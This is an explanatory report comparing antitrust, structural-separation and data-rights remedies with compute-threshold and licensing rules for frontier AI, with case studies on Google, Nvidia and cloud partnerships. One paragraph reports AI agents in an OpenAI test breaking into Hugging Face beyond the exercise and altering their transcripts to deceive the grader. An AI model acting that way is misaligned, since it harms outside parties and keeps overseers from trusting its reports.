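# Antitrust and rights-based remedies versus capability-threshold regulation of AI

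## What are the two toolkits, and what is each meant to prevent?

Supporters of antitrust and rights-based remedies want governments to limit the economic power of artificial intelligence (AI) companies and to protect people from automated decisions that wrong them, for instance over a job, a loan or medical care. Supporters of capability-threshold regulation want special duties for developers of the most capable models, because they fear that such a model could help someone cause mass deaths or could escape its developer's control. These aims can conflict, since some reformers see an agreement among the leading developers to slow AI development as a safety measure, while others see it as a cartel.

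The antitrust and rights-based approach has four main instruments, here called the competition and rights tools. Competition enforcement uses antitrust law against harmful mergers, agreements between rivals and abuses by dominant firms. Structural separation bars a firm that controls one layer of an industry from competing in another. Data rights are people's legal rights over data about them, such as the rights to access it, have it deleted or object to its use. In an algorithmic impact assessment, an organisation reviews and documents how an automated system may affect people, before or during the system's use.

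The other approach also has four tools, here called the threshold tools, which apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) above which legal duties apply; lawmakers use it as a proxy for capability. Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before release. Licensing requires a regulator's permission to build or release a model. A safety framework is a developer's written policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. A capability threshold is a measured ability, such as helping with a biological weapon, that triggers stricter protection.

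### The AI supply chain

An AI product starts with chips. Nvidia is the dominant designer, the Taiwanese firm TSMC is the dominant manufacturer, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres and rent out computing time. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent that time to train models on enormous amounts of text, code and images. Training adjusts a model's parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) step by step until the model predicts the data well. Further training on examples and feedback teaches it to follow instructions. Most of the leading American developers keep the weights to themselves and charge for access. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The final product is an application, such as ChatGPT, a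 coding assistant, or the software that an employer buys to sort job applicants, often from a vendor that has never trained a large model.

In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman groups all this into four layers: hardware, cloud, models and their data, and applications. He finds hardware and cloud the most concentrated, with near-monopolies at several steps in hardware and an oligopoly of three firms in cloud. He calls the model layer more competitive, though even its newer firms are very well funded, and the application layer competitive for now.

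Recent figures mostly support his view of the cloud market. Amazon took 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to the Synergy Research Group data in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Together, the three firms took 61% of a $167.7 billion market. But only about a third of the spending is on AI-specific services, so these shares are only a rough guide to who controls AI computing.

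Chip ownership is a more direct measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share alone at roughly a quarter, and the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5%. These estimates compare chips by rated speed, which can differ from real performance, and leave out chips smuggled into China.

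A company can build frontier models without owning the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing from cloud providers, and one of Anthropic's providers, Google, sells a competing model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10 to 15% of the world's computing supply at the end of 2025, and that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. The line between cloud providers and model developers is also starting to blur. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports that Anthropic and SpaceX have entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time.

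None of these shares proves market power, which is a firm's ability to raise prices, lower quality or shut out rivals without losing its customers. Cloud spending grew 55% in a year, and Google gained three points of market share while Amazon lost three. That is more movement than one would expect in a settled oligopoly, although the biggest winner was already an established firm.

### Two diagnoses

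The AI Now Institute, a policy research group founded in 2017, makes the fullest case for competition and rights tools. In its April 2023 report, *Confronting Tech Power*, the institute called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry the core problem that AI presents. It traced that power to three advantages. Large platforms hold data on people's behaviour that newcomers cannot match. They also own the computing infrastructure, so start-ups rent from the firms they hope to challenge. AI Now's example was Microsoft, which had threatened to cut off Bing search data to customers building rivals to GPT-4. Finally, governments have come to treat the companies as strategic assets in a contest with China, which makes officials reluctant to restrain them. Sitaraman adds that a cloud company with its own models and applications can favour them over those of competitors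 who depend on its servers, which is the mechanism that worries antitrust lawyers most.

A second argument, besides the one about power, concerns automated decisions. The AI Now Institute's 2023 report cites research on discrimination in consumer lending and on racial bias in an algorithm for managing patients' health care. *Artificial Power* (2025), also from the institute, adds that people often do not know that a system has judged them, and have no way to contest the result if they do. On this view, an automated system can do harm because it works badly, though the institute says its case against the industry holds whether or not the technology works well.

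The antitrust and rights-based arguments probably fit together less tightly than their supporters tend to assume. A small vendor with no market power can sell a biased hiring tool, and breaking up the largest cloud companies would not fix it. AI Now's reply is that dominant firms set the pattern for everyone else, as when Google and Facebook made behavioural advertising the business model of the internet and other companies followed. That is plausible for surveillance but less so for a flawed medical algorithm, which is one reason the approach needs data rights and impact assessments as well as antitrust.

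Supporters of threshold tools see the danger in what a model can do. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2023 that AI could be "misused on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and especially biology. A model that has learned expert knowledge can pass it to someone who could never have acquired it alone. In an essay of September 2026, he also warned of a loss of human control over AI systems. Both statements appear in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece hostile to his proposals.

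The same piece recounts the incident that gave these warnings new force. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on ExploitGym, an internal benchmark of the ability to exploit software vulnerabilities. The company's AI agents began to communicate through a software repository that their supposedly separate test environments shared. They worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and then altered the transcripts of their activity to mislead the automated grader. Nobody died, and the test had in effect asked for hacking, but the agents attacked a real company outside the exercise. The incident is evidence that capable systems can overstep their limits, but only indirect evidence that they could cause a catastrophe.

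The AI Now Institute wrote in 2025 that stories of existential risk are often disconnected from people's material lives. In November 2026 its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, pointed to established methods of risk assessment and distinguished real safety concerns from what the institute calls unsubstantiated extinction claims. The dispute is over how much weight to give a harm that has not happened, and whether attention to it distracts regulators from existing harms.

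### What each instrument acts on

Two hypothetical cases show what each toolkit can miss. Suppose a small vendor sells employers a screening program that quietly marks down older applicants. Threshold rules would not cover it, because its model is far below any compute threshold and has no dangerous abilities, but data rights and an impact assessment might catch the problem. Now suppose a start-up with a tiny market share trains a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Competition law and data rights would not apply, because the company has no market power to abuse and has made no decision about anyone, but an evaluation before release might stop the model.

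Depending on the instrument, the law therefore regulates a market, a person's data, a decision system, a model, or the developer's own conduct. Some instruments apply before any harm occurs (ex ante), and others are enforced afterward (ex post). The table gives each instrument in its typical form, but actual laws vary.

| Instrument | Object | Trigger | Timing | Enforcer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
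| Competition enforcement | A market | A merger, an agreement between rivals, or abuse of market power | Ex ante for mergers, mostly ex post otherwise | Competition agencies, state attorneys general, private plaintiffs, courts | Blocked merger, damages or fines, orders to change conduct or sell a business |
| Structural separation | A firm's position across layers | Control of one layer while competing in another | Ex ante as a general rule, ex post as a court remedy | Sector regulator or court | Sale of a business, or a ban on entering the other layer |
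| Data rights | Data about a person, and some decisions based on it | Collection or use of the data, or the person's request | Ex ante duties, ex post complaints | Data protection authorities, attorneys general, courts | Access, correction, deletion, an end to the use, fines |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | An automated system in a particular use | Planned or continuing use in decisions that matter to people | Ex ante, with later reviews | The organisation itself, under an agency's supervision | Changes to the system, disclosure, sometimes an end to its use |
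| Compute threshold | A model | Training compute above a set amount | Ex ante | AI regulator | None of its own: it brings the model under other duties |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | A model's abilities and behaviour | Planned release of a frontier model | Ex ante | Developer, outside testers or a government institute | Added safeguards, delay, or no release |
| Licensing | A model and its developer | Intention to build or release a model above a threshold | Ex ante | Licensing agency | Refusal or withdrawal of permission |
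| Safety framework | A developer's conduct | A model reaches a capability threshold | Ex ante | The developer, and a regulator where law makes the policy binding | Stricter safeguards, a pause, penalties for breach where law provides them |

The antitrust and rights-based side of the table includes precaution as well as after-the-fact law. AI Now's first priority in 2023 was to make companies show that they are doing no harm, as makers of food and medicine must, and the institute wanted authorities to scrutinise mergers for abuses that had not yet occurred. It was also wary of third-party audits, arguing that they shift the work of finding harm from the company to outsiders. A reformer with those views has reason to distrust both weak impact assessments and weak model evaluations.

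Antitrust lawyers care about computing power because it is a scarce input that a few firms control, while designers of compute thresholds treat it as a rough sign of danger. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, so both approaches often lead to the same companies. In the United States, they also raise the same constitutional question, because states have written many of the rules on AI and Congress can displace state law, a power called preemption.

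### The split since 2023

On 16 May 2023, five weeks after AI Now published *Confronting Tech Power*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government might combine "licensing and testing requirements" for models above a threshold of capabilities. He suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences. BigDATAwire (2023) reported that some listeners responded with disdain, while other AI experts applauded. Several senators liked the idea of a new agency. Pillsbury, a law firm, named Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among them. Critics of the industry saw a leading company helping to design its own regulator and alleged regulatory capture, meaning regulation shaped to serve the firms it is supposed to control.

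By 2025 the politics of AI regulation had changed. Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that excessive regulation keeps new entrants out. The AI Now Institute accused companies that had called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 of abandoning that position as power in Washington shifted, and described the contest over AI as "a fight about power, not progress". Sitaraman argued that the safety debate had neglected market structure. He and Tejas Narechania proposed separation between layers of the AI industry and rules of equal access. He also supports a public option in cloud computing, a service that government runs or funds alongside private ones. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* draws its models from the regulation of railways, telecommunications and utilities. Its list of dominant corporations includes OpenAI and Anthropic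 as well as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, so these reformers see two of the companies whose leaders asked for threshold-based regulation as part of the problem.

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter urging wider use of open-weight models. Four days later, employees of frontier AI companies, with help from two policy nonprofits, published *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that the industry may be close to automating AI research and asked the US government to support an international effort to slow down. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to Truthout's *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*. That critique argues that both letters leave private ownership of the technology untouched. In September, Amodei called for regulation of every US frontier company, with outside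 evaluators permanently embedded in the laboratories. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Some people hold both diagnoses, and in March 2026 many of them signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its 33 principles, by the Future of Life Institute's count, include a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone builds them. They also include an end to AI monopolies and a right to delete personal data, even from training sets. The signatories include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, long associated with warnings about catastrophic risk; the economist Daron Acemoglu; Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and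 now runs the Signal Foundation; and both presidents of the consumer group Public Citizen.

However, agreeing on principles is easier than agreeing on statutes. The Project Liberty Institute endorsed the text but said its provisions on liability and competitive AI markets would need more detail before they became policy. Neither AI Now nor the Open Markets Institute is listed among the endorsing organisations.

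## How does competition law reach AI companies?

An AI company can break competition law by agreeing with rivals to limit competition, by abusing a dominant position, or by buying another company in a deal that would harm competition. In the United States, these rules come mainly from the Sherman Act of 1890 and the Clayton Act of 1914. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) do most of the enforcement, though states and injured private parties can also sue. The European Union has similar rules in Articles 101 and 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and in a separate merger regulation, and the European Commission handles the largest cases. None of these laws mentions AI, so enforcers must apply tests that courts developed for older industries.

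### Agreements between rivals

Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a plaintiff must prove that separate companies reached an agreement and that it unreasonably restrained trade. Proving the agreement is often the hard part, since companies that simply watch each other and charge similar prices have done nothing illegal. Courts condemn price fixing and the division of customers between rivals without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefits. Article 101 of the EU treaty works in much the same way and exempts some agreements that leave consumers better off.

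A cartel case typically takes several years. In the United States, it can lead to criminal convictions or to damages of three times the victims' losses. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

So far, competition law's clearest link to AI is pricing software. If competing landlords feed private data into the same program and follow its recommendations, they may get the results of a cartel without meeting. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the Justice Department proposed another settlement in its case over RealPage's rent-setting software. A federal appeals court also revived claims over shared pricing software, emphasizing allegations about nonpublic data and common price recommendations. In the same quarter, a new lawsuit accused leading AI developers of coordinating to slow the technology down.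 Section 1 of the Sherman Act does not apply to a company that acts alone, even a dominant one.

### Abuse of a dominant position

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers conduct by a single company. A plaintiff must define a market, prove that the company has monopoly power in it, and show that the company gained or kept that power by shutting out rivals rather than by offering a better product. The EU's Article 102 requires less market power, and EU courts usually infer dominance from a market share of 50% or more, but the Commission must still prove an abuse.

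Article 102 also forbids dominant companies from exploiting their customers, for instance by charging unfair prices. In *The Global AI Conundrum for Antitrust Agencies*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2024) pointed out that enforcers rarely use this rule because there is so little case law. She was equally sceptical about the rest of Article 102, since more than a decade of European enforcement had barely changed how the largest platforms behave. In the third quarter of 2026 the Commission adopted new guidance on illegal exclusion of rivals by dominant companies. California has passed a ban on monopolisation that takes effect in 2027.

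*United States v. Google* is the best guide to what a dominance case can do to an AI company. The Justice Department and 11 states sued in October 2020, and 38 more states and territories soon filed a similar suit. Google's contracts with phone makers, wireless carriers and browser developers made its search engine the default. In August 2024, after a trial, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements beside the results. He found that the contracts shut rivals out of much of the market and so denied them the scale they needed to improve.

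The government asked for harsh remedies. It wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser at once, and to sell the Android operating system if competition had not recovered after five years. It also wanted to stop nearly all payments for default placement. On 2 September 2025 Mehta refused all of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) sets out his reasons:

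- Precedent allows a court to break up a company only with great caution, and generally only when milder remedies would fail.
- The government had not tied the monopoly closely enough to the illegal contracts, because Google's quality and investment had also helped it stay on top.
- The contracts had not closed Chrome to rivals, and most of its users live outside the United States.
- Selling Chrome would be "incredibly messy and highly risky".
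- A ban on payments could hurt phone makers and the small browser developers that live on Google's money.

The judgment bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini chatbot app. Google can still pay to be the default, for a year at a time, if the payment does not depend on exclusivity. It must share parts of its search index and some data on users' clicks with "qualified competitors", and supply them with search results and advertisements under five-year licences. It must also disclose important changes to its advertising auctions. The judgment lasts six years, and a technical committee of outside experts helps the government enforce it.

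Generative AI barely figured in the original complaint against Google, which came two years before ChatGPT, but Mehta said it had "changed the course of this case". It seems to have pushed him partly toward restraint, because Google now faced well-funded competition. Fortune (2025) reported that venture capitalists had once treated search as a "no fly zone" because of Google's dominance. By 2025, according to the ruling as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*, established companies and start-ups had "hundreds of billions of dollars" for AI products that threaten traditional search.

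However, AI was also a reason to widen the remedies. Google argued that chatbots lay outside the markets in the case. In *United States v. Google LLC* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in December that it had rejected this argument because chatbots meet many of the same needs as a search engine, and Google must not carry its dominance in search over to them. AI companies can therefore qualify for Google's data. The court's restraint was somewhat risky, because Mehta also found that no rival had yet taken market share from Google. He said he was prepared to reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

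The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to share any data, because the committee had not settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or who qualifies. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) also reports Google's argument on appeal that it won its customers fairly, and that AI companies at least should get nothing, since their products "did not even exist" in the period the lawsuit covers.

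The other side has appealed too, and the states told the court that without a payment ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. In November, the committee said that generative AI companies could receive Google's search results with safeguards against "grounding", in which a chatbot builds its answers on them (Koenig 2026, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*). The federal appeals court in Washington will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the complaint.

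In a second case against Google, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that the company had illegally monopolised parts of the market for online advertising technology, but in September 2026 she declined to make it sell its advertising exchange. The government has now proved an illegal monopoly in two cases and failed to get a breakup in either. This gives little reason to expect that a lawsuit will split an AI developer from its cloud business.

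Milder remedies can still achieve a lot. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, describes the 1956 settlement that made AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, license more than 7,800 patents for free. Economists later found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15%, and that small and medium-sized companies produced a significant share of the new patents. The order requiring Google to share its search data rests on a similar idea, though a search index probably goes out of date much faster than a patent. Several rivals and academics who back the government have urged the appeals court to strengthen what they call "relatively modest remedies".

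### Mergers

Merger control is the quickest of these tools and the only one that routinely works before any harm has occurred. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so the government has to predict harm convincingly rather than prove that it has happened. Companies must report large deals and usually wait 30 days before closing. If officials have doubts, they make a "second request" for documents, which often adds many months. To stop the deal, they must go to court. The European Commission can block a deal itself if it would significantly impede effective competition. It has 25 working days for an initial review and roughly 90 more for a full investigation. Instead of blocking a deal, officials can also accept the sale of part of the business or promises about future conduct.

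Nvidia confirmed in September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use Hugging Face to share AI models and datasets, and they have uploaded at least 3 million models, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging Face*. The worry is that Nvidia could use the platform to disadvantage other chipmakers, for instance by making popular models easier to run on its own hardware. The merger would not remove a competitor in chips, since the two companies are not direct rivals.

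The Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's planned purchase of Hugging Face. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the department's questions include whether the purchase would give Nvidia "a fundamental distribution point for AI" (*Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, carried by NDTV). Nvidia says Hugging Face will continue to work with a range of chip, cloud and AI companies, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The inquiry may not lead to any action, since the department routinely asks other companies about proposed mergers.

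The department is also investigating how Nvidia sells its chips, an inquiry that began under President Biden and has continued under President Trump. According to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, one question is whether Nvidia unfairly offered more of its AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and its Groq processors. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired the start-up's engineers in a $20 billion deal in 2025. Microsoft, Google and Amazon made similar deals in 2024 with Inflection, Character.ai and Adept respectively, hiring each start-up's chief executive without buying the company outright. Such deals are awkward to handle under a law written with the purchase of whole companies in mind.

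### Investments that stop short of a merger

The same difficulty arises with cloud companies' multibillion-dollar investments in AI developers. Caffarra wrote that lawyers had limited these deals to minority stakes without formal control so that the companies would not have to report them as mergers. Microsoft invested about $12 billion in OpenAI this way up to 2023.

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2024 the agency used it to order Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). According to press reports and company announcements, Microsoft invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in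 Anthropic.

The staff found that exclusivity terms varied but that several partnerships restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies. Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider since 2019. At least one contract effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on the investor's cloud.

The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' servers. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. The staff called this "circular spending", which makes the investment less risky. One cloud company noted that it could rent the equipment to someone else or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

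The evidence that investors controlled the developers was weaker. Amazon and Google reportedly held only non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had an observer's seat on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one director had served on both companies' boards for more than three years. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. None of this amounts to running the developer, and the staff said the investors had used their rights to different extents.

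Access to information may matter more than board seats. At least one cloud company could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. All three cloud companies sell models that may compete with the models of the developers they fund, and one of the companies in the study described a risk that the investors would "clone" their partners' research.

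Switching cloud providers is also slow. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving 17 months later. Other developers can suffer too. One cloud company wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power.

The staff did not say that anyone had broken the law, and they said their work was neither a legal nor an economic analysis. Two of the FTC's five commissioners objected to the chapter on possible effects. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the contract terms but told readers to skip that chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support conclusions about a whole industry, and that AI might be the most serious challenge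 to the big technology companies since they became dominant. He became the agency's chairman three days after issuing the statement.

His caution about drawing broad conclusions was fair. The staff's information ran only to September 2024, and some of the terms soon changed. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in exchange for the right to match other offers, which it gave up in October. Still, the contracts show that an investor can gain a great deal of influence over a company, and information about it, without owning it.

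British and European officials have run into the same gap. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Between September 2024 and March 2025, it decided that none of them qualified for a merger investigation. By then it had found an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six firms: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) reports that the CMA feared these firms would restrict access to computing power and other inputs to protect themselves from competition, but had so far chosen to monitor the market for AI chips. Kirkwood concludes that efforts to investigate Nvidia around the world have largely stalled.

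The CMA has gone further with Google, giving it "strategic market status" in search in October 2025. This allows the CMA to impose conduct rules on Google's search services, including AI-generated summaries in search results but not the Gemini chatbot. In December 2025 the Commission opened two formal investigations under its dominance rules, one into a Meta policy that restricted rival AI chatbots on WhatsApp and the other into Google's use of publishers' content for its AI products. Both cases are about whether a company is using an established service to get ahead in AI, a concern similar to that in the American search case, rather than about the power of AI developers themselves.

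### Is AI concentrated enough to need intervention?

The main argument against intervention is that the AI market moves too quickly to need it. A company with the best model may lose its lead within weeks, and investors readily fund challengers. Courts are much slower. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025 because it could not show that Meta still had a monopoly. By then TikTok had become a major competitor. The judge assessed the market as it stood at the end of the case, and an AI market could change completely in five years. *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the FTC's appeal will be heard in January.

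Some economic research also supports this. Corrigan cites a well-known study that found an "inverted-U" relationship between competition and innovation. Competition encourages innovation at first, but too much can discourage companies from investing because rivals copy their advances. Even so, he thinks the AI industry is likely to become less competitive, and that waiting too long would let the current leaders entrench themselves.

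The usual reply is that models change rapidly, but market power lies in chips and cloud computing. The developers that keep overtaking one another mostly rent computing power from the same few suppliers. Some of those suppliers, including Amazon and Google, also own shares in developers. Both profit if Anthropic succeeds and may profit from their own models if it doesn't. Caffarra called it a "fundamental point" that competition among applications does not reduce market power further up the supply chain.

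This reply is convincing about who holds power, but less so about what they have done with it. Nvidia faces real challengers in AMD and in the chips that Google designs with Broadcom. The FTC staff showed that cloud companies have the means and perhaps the motive to favour their partners, but not that they had harmed competition. The Justice Department has so far only asked questions about how Nvidia allocates its chips. This limited evidence is a good reason to review mergers carefully and to demand documents, both of which require much less proof than a breakup. It is also a reason to act early, because the market may no longer exist by the time a court has the evidence for a dominance case.

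### What competition law has no test for

Competition authorities have no legal test for whether an AI model is dangerous. They can treat safety as part of a product's quality, but only to the extent that customers notice it and can choose a safer rival. The people most at risk from a model that helps someone make a biological weapon are not its customers. Authorities could therefore approve a merger between two careless developers if enough competitors remained, or win a monopoly case against a careful developer.

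The Google judgment's closest thing to a safety check is its definition of a qualified competitor. To receive Google's data, a company must meet data security standards, agree to audits and pose no risk to national security, and it must prove this again every year. These conditions mostly concern whether the company can be trusted with the data, and none requires an evaluation of its AI models. The judge could therefore name OpenAI as a company that would have no trouble being certified again without knowing what its next model could do.

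## What would structural separation and utility-style rules change?

The US government's search case against Google took nearly five years to reach a final judgment, which did not break up the company. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, would keep antitrust law but not rely on it. They argue that AI also needs rules that apply before a company abuses its position, like the ones Congress wrote for railways and telephone networks.

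American courts have narrowed the antitrust claims that matter most in AI. A plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must show both that a company sold below cost to drive out a rival and that it could later recover its losses. In a price squeeze, a company charges competitors a high price for something they need while selling its own finished product cheaply. Internet providers that bought wholesale access to AT&T's lines made that claim, but they lost in the Supreme Court in 2009 because AT&T had no duty to deal with them. The Court has neither adopted nor rejected the "essential facilities" doctrine, which would require a monopolist to share something that competitors cannot reproduce.

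The other reasons are practical. A lawsuit deals with one company at a time, before a judge who may know little about the technology, and the defendant's market position becomes entrenched in the meantime. Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for these limits, because an application maker will hesitate to sue the company whose model it depends on. Narechania and Sitaraman also worry about the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators at first know too little to regulate a new technology well, and by the time they know enough, the industry is powerful enough to stop them.

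Supporters of these rules see little reason to wait before adopting them, because they expect the industry's structure to stay much the same while the models change. So far, that expectation has been more accurate for cloud computing than for AI developers.

Imagine a cloud company called Northcloud that owns 20% of a laboratory called Alder, rents chips to Alder's rival Birch, and sells a model of its own. When chips are scarce, Northcloud can put Birch at the back of the queue or charge it more. It can also watch how much computing power Birch uses and guess when Birch's next model is due. Google is in roughly this position, since it owns part of Anthropic, rents out computing power and sells Gemini.

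### Separating cloud from models

Narechania and Sitaraman's most important proposal is to separate the cloud layer from the layers above it. Northcloud would have to sell its model business and, presumably, its stake in Alder. It would then sell computing power much as a power company sells electricity, with no product of its own to favour. They would let companies keep chips and cloud together for now, because combining them may have benefits. Google could therefore still design chips for its own data centres, but it could not keep both Google Cloud and Gemini.

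The main advantage of separation is that it is easy to enforce. Enforcers only have to check whether Northcloud owns a model business, and don't have to study its contracts to find out whether it treated Birch fairly.

Their historical example is the Hepburn Act of 1906. Railways that owned coal mines could favour their own coal over that of other shippers, so Congress barred railways from carrying goods in which they had an interest, except timber. The Supreme Court weakened the law in 1909 by deciding that a railway could carry the coal of a mining company whose shares it owned, however many it owned, as long as the mining company was a genuinely separate business. Two years later the Court let the government pursue a railway that allegedly ran its coal company as little more than a department, but ordinary shareholdings remained legal.

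That loophole would be large in the AI industry. The FTC's study of cloud partnerships found that investors could gain influence and confidential information without control. A separation law would have to limit the size of a stake in Alder and specify whether a loan or a share of revenue counts as one.

Even after a complete separation, Northcloud could overcharge everyone or give Alder the best chips under an exclusive contract. Narechania and Sitaraman therefore pair separation with equal-treatment rules.

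### Equal access and the Cursor dispute

A nondiscrimination rule would let Northcloud keep its model and its stake in Alder but require it to serve nearly everyone who asked, publish its prices, and charge its own model team what it charges Birch. Narechania and Sitaraman would consider similar rules for chip designers and manufacturers while chips are scarce, and for developers that sell access to models through an API, the connection that lets other software use a model.

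They regard this as second best to separation. A regulator would have to audit Northcloud's internal dealings or wait for complaints from companies that are afraid to make them. Equal treatment is also hard to define. If Alder promises to spend billions over five years and Birch rents by the week, a discount for Alder may be ordinary business or disguised favouritism.

A dispute in 2026 shows what such a rule would have to decide. Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose among several companies' models. SpaceX, which had combined with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, bought Cursor's parent company for $60 billion in August. According to Fortune (2026), the aim was a strong coding agent to compete with Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and others. The purchase meant that OpenAI was supplying a direct competitor.

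On 28 August OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models on 12 November and would not provide future ones. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs.

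Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic. Programmers could still have reached those models through their own OpenAI accounts or through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. The research firm IDC, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), thought the decision made access to models a competitive tool and strengthened Codex.

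Antitrust law would probably have given Cursor little help, since American courts rarely make a company deal with a rival. Under an equal-access rule, OpenAI would have had to justify cutting Cursor off, and the outcome would have depended on the rule's exceptions. A supplier must be able to drop a customer that breaks its terms, but it could also use a rival's past misconduct as an excuse to shut that rival out. A regulator would want to know whether OpenAI cut off other customers for similar breaches, and whether milder conditions would have been enough.

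In December OpenAI agreed to keep supplying its models, including the most capable ones, to Cursor, which had been renamed Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) says the new contract has stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. This is some evidence that a complete cutoff was unnecessary, although the threat of a cutoff may have produced the better terms. The companies reached this agreement without a regulator. Given the 5% figure, a rule limited to suppliers with market power might not have covered OpenAI.

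### Prices, switching and licences

Equal access is worth little if the price is prohibitive, so regulators have sometimes set prices themselves. They usually add up a utility's operating costs, the yearly loss in value of its equipment and a fair return on its capital, and set prices that bring in the total. Suppose Northcloud spends $10 billion on chips, has operating costs of $1 billion a year and is allowed to earn 10% on its capital. If the chips last five years, it needs $4 billion in the first year: $2 billion for the chips' lost value, $1 billion for operating costs and $1 billion in profit. If the chips last only three years, it needs about $5.3 billion, and its customers pay a third more. A regulator can look up how long power lines last, but it would mostly be guessing about AI chips.

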